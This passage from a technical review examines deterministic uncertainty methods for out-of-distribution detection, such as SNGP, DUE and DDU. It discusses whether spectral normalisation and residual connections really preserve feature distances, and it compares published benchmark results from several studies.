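with K the number of classes. They chose it because it works better for distance-aware models, whose logits return to zero far from the data. But a softmax layer's probabilities don't change if a constant is added to all the logits, while this score does. With ten classes, one logit of 10 and nine of 0 give u = 0.0005. Subtracting 5 from each leaves the probabilities the same but raises u to 0.06. Softmax training gives the network little reason to keep that constant comparable from one image to the next.

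Van Amersfoort and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 and SVHN comparison in 2021, scoring both SNGP and the softmax network by the entropy of their predictions. SNGP's AUROC was 0.940 (standard error 0.006) and the softmax network's was 0.932 (standard error 0.008), a difference within the noise. An ensemble of five reached 0.967. AUROC and AUPR are different measures, so these results can't be compared directly with the earlier AUPR figures.

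For text, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a transformer pretrained on large amounts of writing, to recognise which of 150 services a user was requesting. The OOD inputs were 1,500 requests that fitted none of the services. SNGP had an AUROC of 0.969, compared with 0.897 for a softmax output layer. Its AUPR was 0.880, slightly above the ensemble's 0.862. It took 17 milliseconds per sentence, while the ensemble took 84.

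SNGP remains in use. In *A unified uncertainty-informed approach for risk management of deep learning models*, Xue, Chung and colleagues (2026) found that its accuracy was comparable to that of ensembles and its uncertainty estimates were more consistent. They also turn the estimates into risk levels by choosing a threshold that balances missed and false alarms. They still say that spectral normalisation ensures that the features preserve relative distances, but the theory doesn't support this for coefficients above 1.

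### Uncertainty that shrinks where there is no data

Even without feature collapse, SNGP's output layer can have almost no uncertainty in its logits anywhere in feature space, including regions with no training data. Its cosines extend over the whole space, and each class has only 1,024 weights, so enough data in one region can determine all of them.

The covariance formula shows how this happens. Suppose each training example adds only 0.0001 to the model's precision (the inverse of the variance) for some combination of weights, and the precision starts at 1. After 1,000 examples, the variance of that combination is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. After a million, it is 1/101, or about 0.01. Using more cosines only delays this shrinkage. An exact Gaussian process with this kernel avoids it because it behaves like a model with infinitely many weights, which no finite dataset can determine.

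This explains why, in van Amersfoort and colleagues' regression task, SNGP lost its uncertainty in the gap between the data when the training set grew from 1,000 points to a million. DUE avoids this flaw because its learned points leave the kernel unchanged. Its approximation becomes exact when there are as many learned points as training examples, whereas random features become exact only with infinitely many cosines.

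The flaw may matter less for SNGP's published image results. The regression test summed the precision over every training point, but Liu and colleagues' experiments used a moving average in which each batch replaces 0.1% of the stored precision matrix. By their formula, that matrix settles near the contribution of one typical batch, however large the dataset is. The resulting variance can still rank inputs, though it is not the variance the theory prescribes.

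The shrinkage is also slower in classification, where each example is weighted by p(1 − p). This weight is 0.25 when the predicted probability p is 0.5, but only about 0.001 when p is 0.999. A million examples with p = 0.999 therefore add about as much precision as 1,000 regression points with a noise variance of 1.

### Transformers

Liu and colleagues present SNGP as suitable for transformers, which also have residual connections. But *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that the standard dot-product attention in transformers has no finite Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs, under any of the usual norms.

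An attention layer replaces each item in a sequence by a weighted average of all the items. The weights come from a softmax over the products of that item with the others. Take a sequence of three numbers, 0, a and −a, and leave out the learned matrices. The first item's products are all zero, so it weights the three numbers equally and its output is their average, 0. A small increase in the first item shifts weight towards a and away from −a, and its output changes by

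(2a² + 1) / 3

times the increase. That factor is 1 for a = 1, 67 for a = 10 and 6,667 for a = 100, so no finite K_U covers every a. Limiting the spectral norms of the weight matrices cannot solve this. Halving the products, for example, only halves the a² term, which still grows without limit. For the same reason, rescaling the weights by a fixed amount cannot bring L below 1 for an attention block over all inputs, and the residual-block bound never applies.

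Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant for inputs of limited size, because its output changes smoothly with the input, but the constant can be very large. In the example, it is at least 67 if the numbers can be as large as 10, and at least 6,667 if they can be as large as 100.

BERT applies layer normalisation after each residual connection, subtracting the mean of a vector's coordinates and dividing by their standard deviation. The block is therefore not of the form x + g(x). Even if g is zero, so that the residual connection leaves its input unchanged, the normalisation maps both (1, −1) and (3, −3) to (1, −1), before the layer's learned scale and shift.

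In their BERT experiment, Liu and colleagues applied spectral normalisation, with c = 0.95, only to one dense layer between the transformer and the output. That layer has no residual connection, so the constraint limits how much it can stretch distances between inputs but not how much it can shrink them. They left the transformer layers unconstrained because they judged that BERT's pretraining, in which it learns to fill in missing words, already preserved distances between sentences, and that more regularisation might harm its predictions and calibration.

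## Networks that reduce dimension cannot preserve all distances

A residual block computes x + g(x), which requires its input and output to have the same number of dimensions. Its lower bound on distances depends on that. Most image classifiers reduce the number of dimensions somewhere: the network in DUE turns the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image into 640 features. Smith and colleagues proved in 2021 that such a network can't be bi-Lipschitz, whatever its weights:

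If f maps ℝⁿ to ℝᵐ and m < n, then f is not bi-Lipschitz.

They don't claim that the mathematics is new, since it follows from a theorem Brouwer published in 1911. But the papers that introduced DUQ, SNGP, DUE and DDU overlooked it, including those by some of the same researchers.

### Why the theorem holds

If f were bi-Lipschitz, it would be continuous, because K_U is finite, and it would give distinct inputs distinct features, because K_L is positive. An open region is one that contains a small ball around each of its points. Brouwer's theorem states that a continuous function from ℝⁿ to ℝⁿ that gives distinct inputs distinct outputs maps every open region to an open region. Adding n − m zeros to the end of each feature vector would turn f into such a function. But the last coordinate of every output would then be zero, so the outputs could not contain a ball, which has points with different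 last coordinates. This contradicts Brouwer's theorem, so f cannot be bi-Lipschitz.

The proof works for any open region, however small, so restricting pixel values to between 0 and 1 doesn't help. It also shows that any continuous network with fewer features than inputs gives exactly the same features to some pair of distinct inputs, which is total collapse. The two inputs can be far apart, because by the Borsuk–Ulam theorem every sphere in the input space, however large, has two opposite points with the same features.

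Smith and colleagues also describe how to find such pairs, at least approximately. For a short step t,

f(x + t) ≈ f(x) + J(x)t

where J(x) is the Jacobian, the m × n matrix of derivatives of each feature with respect to each input number. When m < n, there are at least n − m independent directions for which J(x)t = 0. They form the null space of J(x), and with 3,072 inputs and 640 features there are at least 2,432 of them. A step of length ε in the null space changes the features only by an amount of order ε². The next step uses the null space at the new point, and so on, with no two steps pointing against each other.

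After N steps, the path has length C = Nε. The features have changed by at most order Nε² = Cε, while the input has moved at least C/√n from its starting point. Taking twice as many steps of half the length keeps C the same and halves the bound on the feature change.

For example, let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + x₂² and start at (1, 0), where the feature is 1. A step of length ε at right angles to the gradient adds exactly ε² to the feature. After 100 steps of length 0.01, the feature is 1.01 and the input is about 0.96 from where it started. With 1,000 steps of length 0.001, the input moves about as far but the feature reaches only 1.001. The path approximately follows a circle on which f is constant.

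### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers the whole input space, and almost all of that space consists of images that look like static. Natural images may lie close to a set with far fewer dimensions, and a network can preserve distances on that set even if it collapses distances elsewhere. For example, the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ has no positive K_L on the plane, but it preserves every distance on the line x₂ = 0. On any finite collection of images, K_L is positive as long as no two images have exactly the same features. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a network will confuse CIFAR-10 with SVHN.

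This is of limited help for OOD detection, because OOD inputs may lie off the set that contains the familiar images. If the training data lie on the line x₂ = 0, the input (1, 1000) is far from all of them but has the same feature as (1, 0).

### The frequency argument

Smith and colleagues looked for a weaker property that networks with downsampling could have. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, where low frequencies describe broad shapes and gradual shading, and high frequencies describe fine texture and sharp edges. They argue that downsampling loses only high frequencies, and that normalised residual blocks preserve differences in the low ones.

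A strided convolution, which moves its filter two pixels at a time, gives the same result as an ordinary convolution followed by dropping every second row and column. A pooling layer is likewise equivalent to a dense operation that keeps the image size, followed by a step that drops pixels. In both cases, only the dropping step reduces the size, and it has no learned weights.

By the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem, keeping every D-th pixel loses no information if the image contains only frequencies below 1/D of the highest it could hold. Higher frequencies end up looking like lower ones, which is called aliasing. For example, dropping every second pixel turns the striped row 1, 0, 1, 0 into 1, 1, the same as a uniformly white row would give. Smith and colleagues blur the image before dropping pixels, so the stripes become grey instead of white. Blurring doesn't save any information, but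 it makes clear that the lost information is the high frequencies.

A network that halves the image size twice can represent only the lowest quarter of the frequencies in its final feature map. If two images differ in those frequencies, dropping pixels can't remove the difference, but a residual block might. The theorem that is meant to exclude this has two conditions:

1. The function g has a Lipschitz constant L below 1.
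2. The difference between the two inputs to each ReLU is low-frequency dominant, which means that the low band contains more of the difference than any other band of the same width.

The second condition is there because of the ReLU. A convolution scales each frequency separately, but a ReLU sets negative values to zero and can thereby move part of a difference from one frequency to another. According to a lemma in the paper, a ReLU can't increase the low-frequency distance when condition 2 holds. With H for the filter that keeps only low frequencies, the triangle inequality then gives

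‖H(f(x)) − H(f(y))‖ ≥ (1 − L) · ‖H(x) − H(y)‖

This is the residual-block bound again, restricted to low frequencies.

The lemma is false as stated, however, and three pixels are enough to show it. Let H keep only the average of the row, and take

x = (1, 1, −1) and y = (0, 0, −0.6)

The difference between x and y is (1, 1, −0.4). Its Fourier amplitude is 1.6 at frequency zero and 1.4 at each of the other two frequencies, so condition 2 holds. Let g(x) = −0.8 · ReLU(x), which has L = 0.8. The block's outputs are f(x) = (0.2, 0.2, −1) and f(y) = (0, 0, −0.6), and both have an average of −0.2. The averages of x and y differed by 0.53, so the block removed the whole difference, although the bound requires at least a fifth of it to remain. Amplitudes can cancel, but the proof treats them as positive amounts that a ReLU can only spread out. Here the ReLU removed the −0.4 that was offsetting part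 of the average difference.

Even if the lemma were true, it would cover only one block at a time. Condition 2 must also hold at every later feature map, and Smith and colleagues couldn't prove that it does whenever it holds for the input images. They think a proof would need further assumptions or a different architecture. The argument also doesn't extend past the final feature map. A Wide ResNet then computes its feature vector by averaging each channel over all positions, and this averaging removes every frequency except zero.

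### Checks on trained networks

The bound may still hold for the images that networks process in practice. Smith and colleagues tested this on Wide ResNets trained on Fashion-MNIST, with 25 training runs per setting. They measured how often individual images and their feature maps were low-frequency dominant. They also measured how often g reduced the low-frequency distance between two images. When g does this, the block can't cancel that distance. Condition 2 concerns the difference between two inputs, so the measurement on individual images and feature maps tests it only indirectly.

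| Spectral normalisation coefficient | Dominant, input images | Dominant, feature maps | Distance reduced, first block | Distance reduced, second block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 86% | 18–48% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.99 | 86% | 18–51% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 86% | 24–53% | 98% | 100% |
| 6 | 86% | 24–53% | 95% | 92% |
| 9 | 86% | 25–54% | 100% | 85% |
| None | 86% | 24–53% | 100% | 86% |

In the third and fourth blocks, g reduced the distance in every test at every setting, so the distance shrank far more often than the images and feature maps were low-frequency dominant. Smith and colleagues say their condition is probably much stricter than necessary.

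The 100% results for coefficients below 1 may be weaker evidence than they look, because the paper describes the test in two ways. The filter H acts either on the outputs of g or on the images before they enter g. Any g with a Lipschitz constant below 1 passes the second version automatically, since it reduces the distance between any two inputs.

The percentages also don't show how much of the distance remains. A block passes the test even if g cancels 99.9% of the low-frequency difference. And the pairs came from within one dataset, so the test doesn't measure distances between familiar and OOD images.

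The 86% without normalisation suggests that ordinary training already produces blocks that mostly don't cancel low-frequency differences. On CIFAR-10, with a much larger network, g reduced the distance in every test in all 13 blocks, with or without spectral normalisation. If normalised networks detect OOD inputs better on CIFAR-10, this property can't be the reason, because the unnormalised ones have it too. Normalisation mattered more on handwritten digits, where a coefficient below 1 raised the share in the first block from 60% to 100%. But the digit networks detected pictures of clothing as OOD almost perfectly at every setting, with an AUROC of at least 0.9997, so that task is too easy to show whether the property helps.

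Networks with coefficients above 1 often failed the test early in training and mostly passed it later. Smith and colleagues have no theoretical explanation for this. They had moved batch normalisation from the residual branches to between the blocks, because keeping its Lipschitz constant below 1 made training difficult. Their measurements therefore don't cover how much batch normalisation stretches or shrinks distances.

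### Searching for collapsed pairs

Pairs of natural images may rarely collapse, but a search can find pairs that nearly do. Computing the null space of the Jacobian at every step would be too slow in a large network, so Smith and colleagues used a faster search. It starts near an image x₀. At each step, it computes the gradient of ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖, draws a random direction, removes the component along the gradient, and moves a small distance in the remaining direction. This keeps the feature distance roughly constant while the image drifts away from x₀. Restricting the random directions to low or high frequencies controls how the image changes.

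In the CIFAR-10 networks, the search moved each image by about 4.5. The table shows how far the features moved.

| Coefficient | Any frequency | High frequencies only | Low frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| None | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The low-frequency changes moved the features least, although, by the frequency argument, networks should preserve these changes best. A coefficient of 0.9 increased the feature movement by about a third compared with no normalisation. The distances aren't adjusted for scale, so this increase may reflect either greater sensitivity or larger features overall. For the same reason, it is hard to tell how severe the collapse is. A movement of 0.67 counts as partial collapse only if typical distances between features are much larger.

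Smith and colleagues conclude that condition 2 fails in the later layers for these images, even when the change to the input is purely low-frequency. To test this, they inserted a low-pass filter after every residual block, which forces the condition to hold. The search no longer found low-frequency changes that barely moved the features. It still found high-frequency changes that did so, as expected, because the filters remove high frequencies.

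The filters greatly reduced accuracy, though the paper gives no figure. Some loss is unsurprising, because fine detail often helps to tell classes apart, and a network that filters after every block can hardly use it.

### Reversible networks

A network can be bi-Lipschitz if it never reduces the number of dimensions. Reversible networks replace downsampling with rearrangement. They can turn each 2 × 2 square of pixels into one pixel with four times as many channels, so a 32 × 32 image with three channels becomes a 16 × 16 image with twelve. Both contain 3,072 numbers, and the rearrangement leaves every distance unchanged. Residual blocks with L below 1 can then process the result without losing the lower bound.

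Some reversible designs use coupling layers instead. A coupling layer splits its input into two halves, a and b, and outputs a and b + h(a). Subtracting h(a) recovers b, so the layer is invertible for any function h. Invertibility prevents distinct inputs from mapping to the same output, but they can still end up very close together. With h(a) = 100a, the layer maps the step (1, −100) to (1, 0), which shrinks its length by a factor of about 100. *Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Łojasiewicz Networks* (Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester, 2024) cites earlier work in which invertible networks became impossible to invert numerically for this reason.

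Van Amersfoort and colleagues decided against reversible networks for DUE because these networks use considerably more memory and can be difficult to train. Smith and colleagues consider them impractical for anything larger than low-resolution images like those in CIFAR-10. The uncertainty score also takes a lot of computation, because a reversible network keeps as many features as there are numbers in the input. A 224 × 224 colour photograph has 150,528 numbers, and a covariance matrix for that many features has about 11 billion distinct entries.

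### Setting the two constants directly

Two constructions from 2024 let the user choose K_L and K_U before training, and any weights that training finds will respect them. Wang and colleagues built theirs, BiLipNet, from layers of the form F(x) = μx + H(x), where H is now a small network rather than a filter. Each layer satisfies

(F(x) − F(y)) · (x − y) ≥ μ · ‖x − y‖²

In words, when the input moves, the output moves at least μ times as far in the same direction, which implies a lower constant of μ. An ordinary residual block gets its lower bound by keeping g small in every direction. In BiLipNet, H can be large as long as its output doesn't move against the direction of the input's movement. For example, BiLipNet allows H(x) = 3x with μ = 1 if the upper constant is at least 4, but the residual-block bound would not apply to this H.

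Wang and colleagues compute the weights of H from unrestricted parameters, using formulas that guarantee the inequality. Standard training methods can then adjust those parameters. These layers alternate with orthogonal layers, which can rotate the data but don't change distances. The constants of successive layers still multiply, as in a residual network, but each layer's bound is tighter because it takes all the weights in H into account together. A deep, wide BiLipNet has about 1.5 times as many parameters as a spectrally normalised network of the same shape.

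Kinoshita and Toyoizumi control the whole function with just two numbers, α and β. They start with a network G whose output is a convex function of its input, and define

F(y) = G(y) + ‖y‖²/(2β)

f(x) = y*(x) + αx, where y*(x) is the y that maximises x · y − F(y)

At the maximum, the gradient of F at y equals x, so y* is the inverse of that gradient. The quadratic term makes the gradient multiply every distance by at least 1/β, so y* multiplies distances by at most β. When x changes, the change in y*(x) also never has a component in the opposite direction. Adding αx to y*(x) therefore gives a function f that multiplies distances by at least α and at most α + β.

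For example, with one input, G(y) = y²/2, α = 0.5 and β = 3, the gradient of F is 4y/3. Setting it equal to x gives y* = 0.75x and therefore f(x) = 1.25x, whose slope lies between the limits of 0.5 and 3.5. Training changes G, and the slope of f can vary with x, but it always stays within those limits.

Each prediction requires solving an optimisation problem. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi estimate that a single iteration takes about ten times the computation of an ordinary network. If the solver stops early, the guarantee is incomplete, because they proved an upper bound for a finite number of steps but couldn't prove the lower bound that prevents collapse. A single unit can represent only gradients of convex functions, so it can't represent even a quarter-turn of the plane, which preserves every distance. Stacking units makes more functions representable but loosens the bounds.

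The two methods also differ in how much of the permitted range they use. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi trained small networks to fit a line with a sudden jump, where the best slope is the steepest the network allows. With the slope limited to 50, their own network used 99.9% of the limit, spectral normalisation 32.5% and BiLipNet 6.8%. With a limit of 5, BiLipNet used 98.0% and spectral normalisation 80.1%. They tested BiLipNet without its orthogonal layers. In a similar test by Wang and colleagues, the complete BiLipNet used much more of the range than spectral normalisation did.

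### What the guaranteed networks achieved

For uncertainty estimation, Kinoshita and Toyoizumi used their network as the feature extractor in DUQ, in place of the gradient penalty. On the two crescents, α = 2 and β = 4 gave a smaller region of certainty around the data than DUQ did, with 99.5% accuracy. They chose these values without OOD data by looking for high accuracy and a large α. Demanding too much sensitivity made classification impossible. With α = 5, accuracy was close to 50% for every β they tried. Training was also fragile, since raising β from 4 to 5 with α = 2 reduced accuracy to 52%, even though the looser limit permits every function that the tighter one does.

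The image results also favoured the new network:

| Training data and OOD data | AUROC, DUQ | AUROC, new network | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST at 14 × 14 pixels, MNIST | 0.870 ± 0.040 | 0.876 ± 0.008 | 0.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST at 14 × 14 pixels, NotMNIST | 0.852 ± 0.010 | 0.960 ± 0.009 | 0.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST at full size, MNIST | 0.862 ± 0.035 | 0.896 ± 0.008 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST at full size, NotMNIST | 0.900 ± 0.024 | 0.964 ± 0.005 | 0 |
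| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.83 | 0.89 | not given |

None of these experiments tests a network that is bi-Lipschitz from image to score. For the full-size images, α was zero, so the network had no positive lower bound, and it kept only 50 of its 784 output coordinates. For the smaller images, α was positive, but pooling had already reduced each image from 784 pixels to 196, and DUQ's class matrices then reduced the 256 features to 100 numbers per class. For CIFAR-10, the constrained network only preprocessed the images for an ordinary DUQ network, which could still collapse them.

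The NotMNIST scores were nearly the same with α = 0.2 and α = 0 (0.960 and 0.964), though the image sizes also differed. This suggests much of the gain came from something other than the lower bound, perhaps the limit on stretching or the different architecture. The DUQ baselines were also weak, since DUQ's original convolutional version had scored 0.955 on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, well above both networks here. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi also tried BiLipNet inside DUQ but found no competitive settings.

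When the input and output sizes differ, they join two of their networks with a matrix that drops the extra coordinates. They acknowledge that only the upper bound holds when the output is smaller, but add that this design can represent any bi-Lipschitz function that maps to fewer dimensions. By the theorem of Smith and colleagues, no such functions exist.

*Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) judges whether a trained network's features have collapsed by measuring how tightly the features of each class cluster, instead of constraining the network to prevent collapse.

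## What controlled comparisons show

The theory behind spectral normalisation does not cover the coefficients that researchers use, so the case for it depends on experiments. To show that the constraint improves OOD detection, an experiment must compare networks that differ only in that constraint. Many published comparisons also change the architecture, the output layer or the uncertainty score.

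### Deep kernels with and without the constraint

In 2021 van Amersfoort and colleagues trained two deep kernel models on CIFAR-10 and used the entropy of the models' predictions to distinguish CIFAR-10 images from SVHN images. The models were SV-DKL, which places its inducing points on a grid, and Bradshaw and colleagues' GPDNN, which learns where to place them. DUE is GPDNN with the constraint and a simpler training procedure.

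| Model | Feature extractor | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SV-DKL | VGG-19 | 93.6% | 0.498 |
| SV-DKL | Wide ResNet, spectral normalisation | 95.7% | 0.959 |
| GPDNN | VGG-19 | 93.7% | 0.876 |
| GPDNN (DUE) | Wide ResNet, spectral normalisation | 95.6% | 0.958 |

The gains of 0.461 and 0.082 are the joint effect of a new architecture and spectral normalisation. A VGG-19 has no residual connections, and it also differs from a Wide ResNet in depth and width. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint, which van Amersfoort and colleagues conclude is crucial for good uncertainty estimates.

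The paper does not report a result for a Gaussian process on a Wide ResNet without normalisation. Its closest result is for an unnormalised Wide ResNet with a softmax layer, which had an AUROC of 0.932. That is two thirds of the way from 0.876 to 0.958, so the architecture may account for most of the gain, though the different output layer makes the comparison inexact.

The output layer mattered a great deal on the VGG-19. The two unconstrained models had the same type of feature extractor and almost the same accuracy, but their AUROCs differed by 0.378. On the normalised Wide ResNet, the difference was 0.001. An AUROC near 0.5 doesn't prove that every SVHN image collapsed, because a nearly constant score gives the same result.

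The comparison on the two crescents also failed to isolate normalisation. DUE used a residual network with a normalisation coefficient of 0.95, low enough for the residual-block bound to hold, and was confident only near the data. The Gaussian process that was confident far from the data used a fully connected network with neither residual connections nor normalisation. Liu and colleagues isolated normalisation in a 2022 test on the same crescents, and found that a residual network without it was still confident in places far from the data.

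DUE also did well on a regression task with about 750 cases from the Infant Health and Development Program. The model predicts how much each individual would benefit from a treatment and refers the most uncertain cases to an expert. Referring the most uncertain 10% instead of a random 10% reduced DUE's error on the remaining cases from 0.91 to 0.48. For an ensemble of five networks, the error fell from 1.14 to 0.76. The experiment did not include a version of DUE without normalisation, so the result supports the method as a whole rather than the constraint specifically.

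### DDU as a simpler test

Mukhoti and colleagues designed DDU to test whether the special output layers of DUQ and SNGP are necessary. DDU trains an ordinary softmax classifier with residual connections and spectral normalisation, then fits one Gaussian per class to its features.

DDU treats the softmax prediction as unreliable when an input's feature density is low, and uses softmax entropy to judge whether the input is ambiguous when the density is high. It keeps the softmax layer because the Gaussians are worse at predicting class probabilities. On CIFAR-10, using the Gaussians for classification raised the calibration error from 2.2% to 4.1%, while accuracy barely changed.

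DDU also makes two small changes to the residual network. When a block halves the image size, its shortcut normally uses only the top-left pixel of each 2 × 2 square, but DDU averages all four. DDU also replaces ReLU with leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero.

The table gives AUROCs for a Wide ResNet, averaged over 25 runs. Tiny ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

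| Method | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-100, SVHN | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 | 0.774 | 0.815 |
| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 | did not converge | did not converge |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 | 0.857 | 0.789 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 | 0.875 | 0.831 |
| Ensemble of 5, entropy | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.830 |

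DDU had the highest AUROC of the single-pass methods on all five pairs and matched or beat the ensemble on four. These results show that good OOD detection doesn't need a distance-based output layer, at least on these datasets. They don't show what the constraint contributes, because DDU differs from the softmax baseline in both its training and its score.

The advantage was smaller on some other architectures. With a ResNet-50, DDU scored 0.948 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and softmax entropy scored 0.938. On ImageNet against ImageNet-O, a set of unfamiliar photographs chosen because they fool classifiers, DDU scored 0.594 with a ResNet-50, while softmax entropy was at chance. With a VGG-16, DDU scored 0.517.

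### Dirty-MNIST

Mukhoti and colleagues looked for feature collapse using Dirty-MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 120,000 training images, half clean and half ambiguous. The table shows how well networks trained on it detected small pictures of clothing.

| Network | AUROC, softmax entropy | AUROC, feature density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.842 | 0.714 |
| VGG-16 | 0.840 | 0.890 |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation | 0.830 | 0.999 |

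The entropy scores are almost the same for all three networks because ambiguous digits and clothing both produce high entropies. Density can separate the two, but its success depends heavily on the network, and with LeNet it did worse than entropy.

This experiment doesn't include a ResNet-18 without normalisation, so it can't separate the effect of the constraint from that of the architecture. Normalisation may not have been necessary, since the residual networks that Smith and colleagues trained on ordinary digits detected clothing almost perfectly with or without it.

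The active learning experiments have a similar gap. Reaching 90% accuracy on clean digits took 160 labels with DDU, 245 with softmax entropy and 155 with the disagreement within an ensemble of three. On mostly ambiguous digits, DDU clearly beat SNGP, DUQ and the feature density of a VGG-16, but the VGG-16 again lacked both the residual connections and the normalisation.

### The same density with and without normalisation

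In their appendix, Mukhoti and colleagues isolate the effect of the constraint. They trained a Wide ResNet and a VGG-16, each with and without spectral normalisation, and scored every network by both entropy and feature density. Each cell below gives the AUROC without normalisation, then with it.

| Network and score | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-100, SVHN | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet |
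|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, density | 0.961 → 0.979 | 0.909 → 0.913 | 0.906 → 0.911 | 0.875 → 0.875 | 0.781 → 0.831 |
| Wide ResNet, entropy | 0.944 → 0.941 | 0.894 → 0.900 | 0.884 → 0.891 | 0.774 → 0.854 | 0.815 → 0.826 |
| VGG-16, density | 0.893 → 0.896 | 0.866 → 0.864 | 0.868 → 0.866 | 0.757 → 0.760 | 0.743 → 0.741 |
| VGG-16, entropy | 0.858 → 0.875 | 0.825 → 0.827 | 0.831 → 0.833 | 0.767 → 0.772 | 0.764 → 0.766 |

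For the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, normalisation cut the share of wrongly ranked pairs from 3.9% to 2.1%. This drop is many times the reported uncertainty of the averages, so it isn't noise. Against CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the share fell by only about 0.4 percentage points.

Even without normalisation, the Wide ResNet's feature density beat softmax entropy and DUQ on all three CIFAR-10 pairs. It also beat SNGP on two of them and came within 0.002 of it on the third. On SVHN, about half of DDU's improvement over softmax entropy came from using density as the score instead of entropy, and half came from normalisation. On the other two OOD sets, about four fifths came from the change of score.

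The results for networks trained on CIFAR-100 are less consistent. Normalisation made no difference to the density score against SVHN but added 0.050 against Tiny ImageNet, where density without normalisation was worse than entropy. It also raised the entropy score against SVHN by 0.080. Entropy does not measure distance from the training data, so preserving distances for a density score can't fully explain the effect of normalisation. Normalisation might also have changed how the classifier trains, since accuracy rose from 80.3% to 81.0%.

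Normalisation changed the VGG-16's density score by less than 0.004 in either direction. This fits the theory, in which spectral normalisation gives no lower bound on distances in a network without residual connections.

In the main text, Mukhoti and colleagues present these results as further support for the bi-Lipschitz constraint. In the appendix, they call the effect of normalisation on the Wide ResNet "minimal" and suggest that the residual connections matter more. The results fit the appendix's interpretation better, except for the two larger gains. However, the VGG-16 and the Wide ResNet differ in depth, width and accuracy (93.6% and 96.0% on CIFAR-10) as well as in residual connections. Some of the apparent effect of normalisation may also come from DDU's new shortcuts and leaky ReLUs, if only the normalised networks had them.

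### Removing only the residual connections

Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, separated the effect of residual connections from that of the rest of the architecture. They compared three versions of the same network: one without its residual connections, the standard one, and one with spectral normalisation added to the standard one. They tested each version with two output layers, DUE's Gaussian process and NatPN, which estimates feature density with a normalising flow, a flexible density model built from invertible layers.

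In a toy problem with two Gaussian classes at the same height, the network without residual connections collapsed the vertical direction. Residual connections alone largely prevented this. Networks with normalisation and a high coefficient behaved like those with residual connections alone, as expected if the limit set by the coefficient rarely took effect. Charpentier and colleagues therefore attribute most of the protection against collapse to the residual connections.

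This conflicts with the crescent experiment of Liu and colleagues, in which a residual network collapsed without normalisation. Both results come from two-dimensional problems, but with different output layers. Residual connections make it easier for a network to keep information but don't force it to, so different training problems can give different results.

On images, the constrained networks had similar or better OOD detection when trained on the simpler datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. The constraint did not significantly improve detection for CIFAR-100 or for Camelyon, which contains microscope images of tissue. Charpentier and colleagues used validation data to choose coefficients of 4 for DUE and 5 for NatPN, so their constrained networks had no guaranteed lower bound either. Removing residual connections can also make a network harder to train, so part of the measured benefit of these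 connections may come from better training rather than greater sensitivity.

Charpentier and colleagues also tested a reconstruction term, which penalises the network if an added decoder can't recover the input from the features. In the toy problem, the features still collapsed onto a line. On images, the term helped a little with MNIST but not with CIFAR-100, and the reconstructed CIFAR images lost fine detail.

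The loss measures reconstruction only on training images, so it doesn't directly control the features of unfamiliar ones. In the image experiments, the decoder read features from before the final pooling layer, so information could reach the decoder and still be missing from the features that the uncertainty score used.

The constraint reduced accuracy on shifted data. Charpentier and colleagues trained networks on grey digits and tested them on digits with one of the three colour channels set to zero. Networks that kept colour in their features did worse on these digits. The researchers suggest that features irrelevant to the task can introduce spurious correlations. But colour doesn't vary in the grey training set, so the networks can't learn a correlation between colour and the label. A simpler explanation is that colour moves the features to places where the output layer had no training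 data. The same movement would help a detector flag coloured digits, which Charpentier and colleagues also used as OOD images.

### Tests on a shared backbone

Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, compared complete methods on the same type of network, a ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They chose each method's regularisation strength by its validation loss and averaged results over five runs. Using the same type of network removes the differences in architecture between the original papers, but the methods still differ in their constraints and their scores.

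On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC was 0.937 for an ensemble, 0.925 for SNGP, 0.843 for DUQ and 0.663 for DDU. DCU had the highest, at 0.992. Like DDU, it fits Gaussians to the features, but it trains the network to tell individual images apart. MIR, which combines a density with a reconstruction term, reached 0.916. MIR's result doesn't necessarily contradict what Charpentier and colleagues found, because the comparison didn't include a version of MIR without that term.

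Mukhoti and colleagues had measured an AUROC of 0.948 for DDU with a ResNet-50, far above the other study's 0.663. Classification accuracy also differed between the two studies, at 94.9% and 88.4%, so the training must have been different. Yet the two studies' ensembles differed by only about 0.01 in AUROC, which suggests that DDU's density depends much more on the details of training than an ensemble's disagreement does.

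A small difference in how the score was computed can't explain the gap. Postels and colleagues used the density of the most likely Gaussian, while Mukhoti and colleagues summed the densities of all ten. With equally common classes, this changes the log density by at most log 10, about 2.3. Using a smaller network, Mukhoti and colleagues measured an average log density of about −325 for CIFAR-10 test images.

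#### Uncertainty on corrupted images

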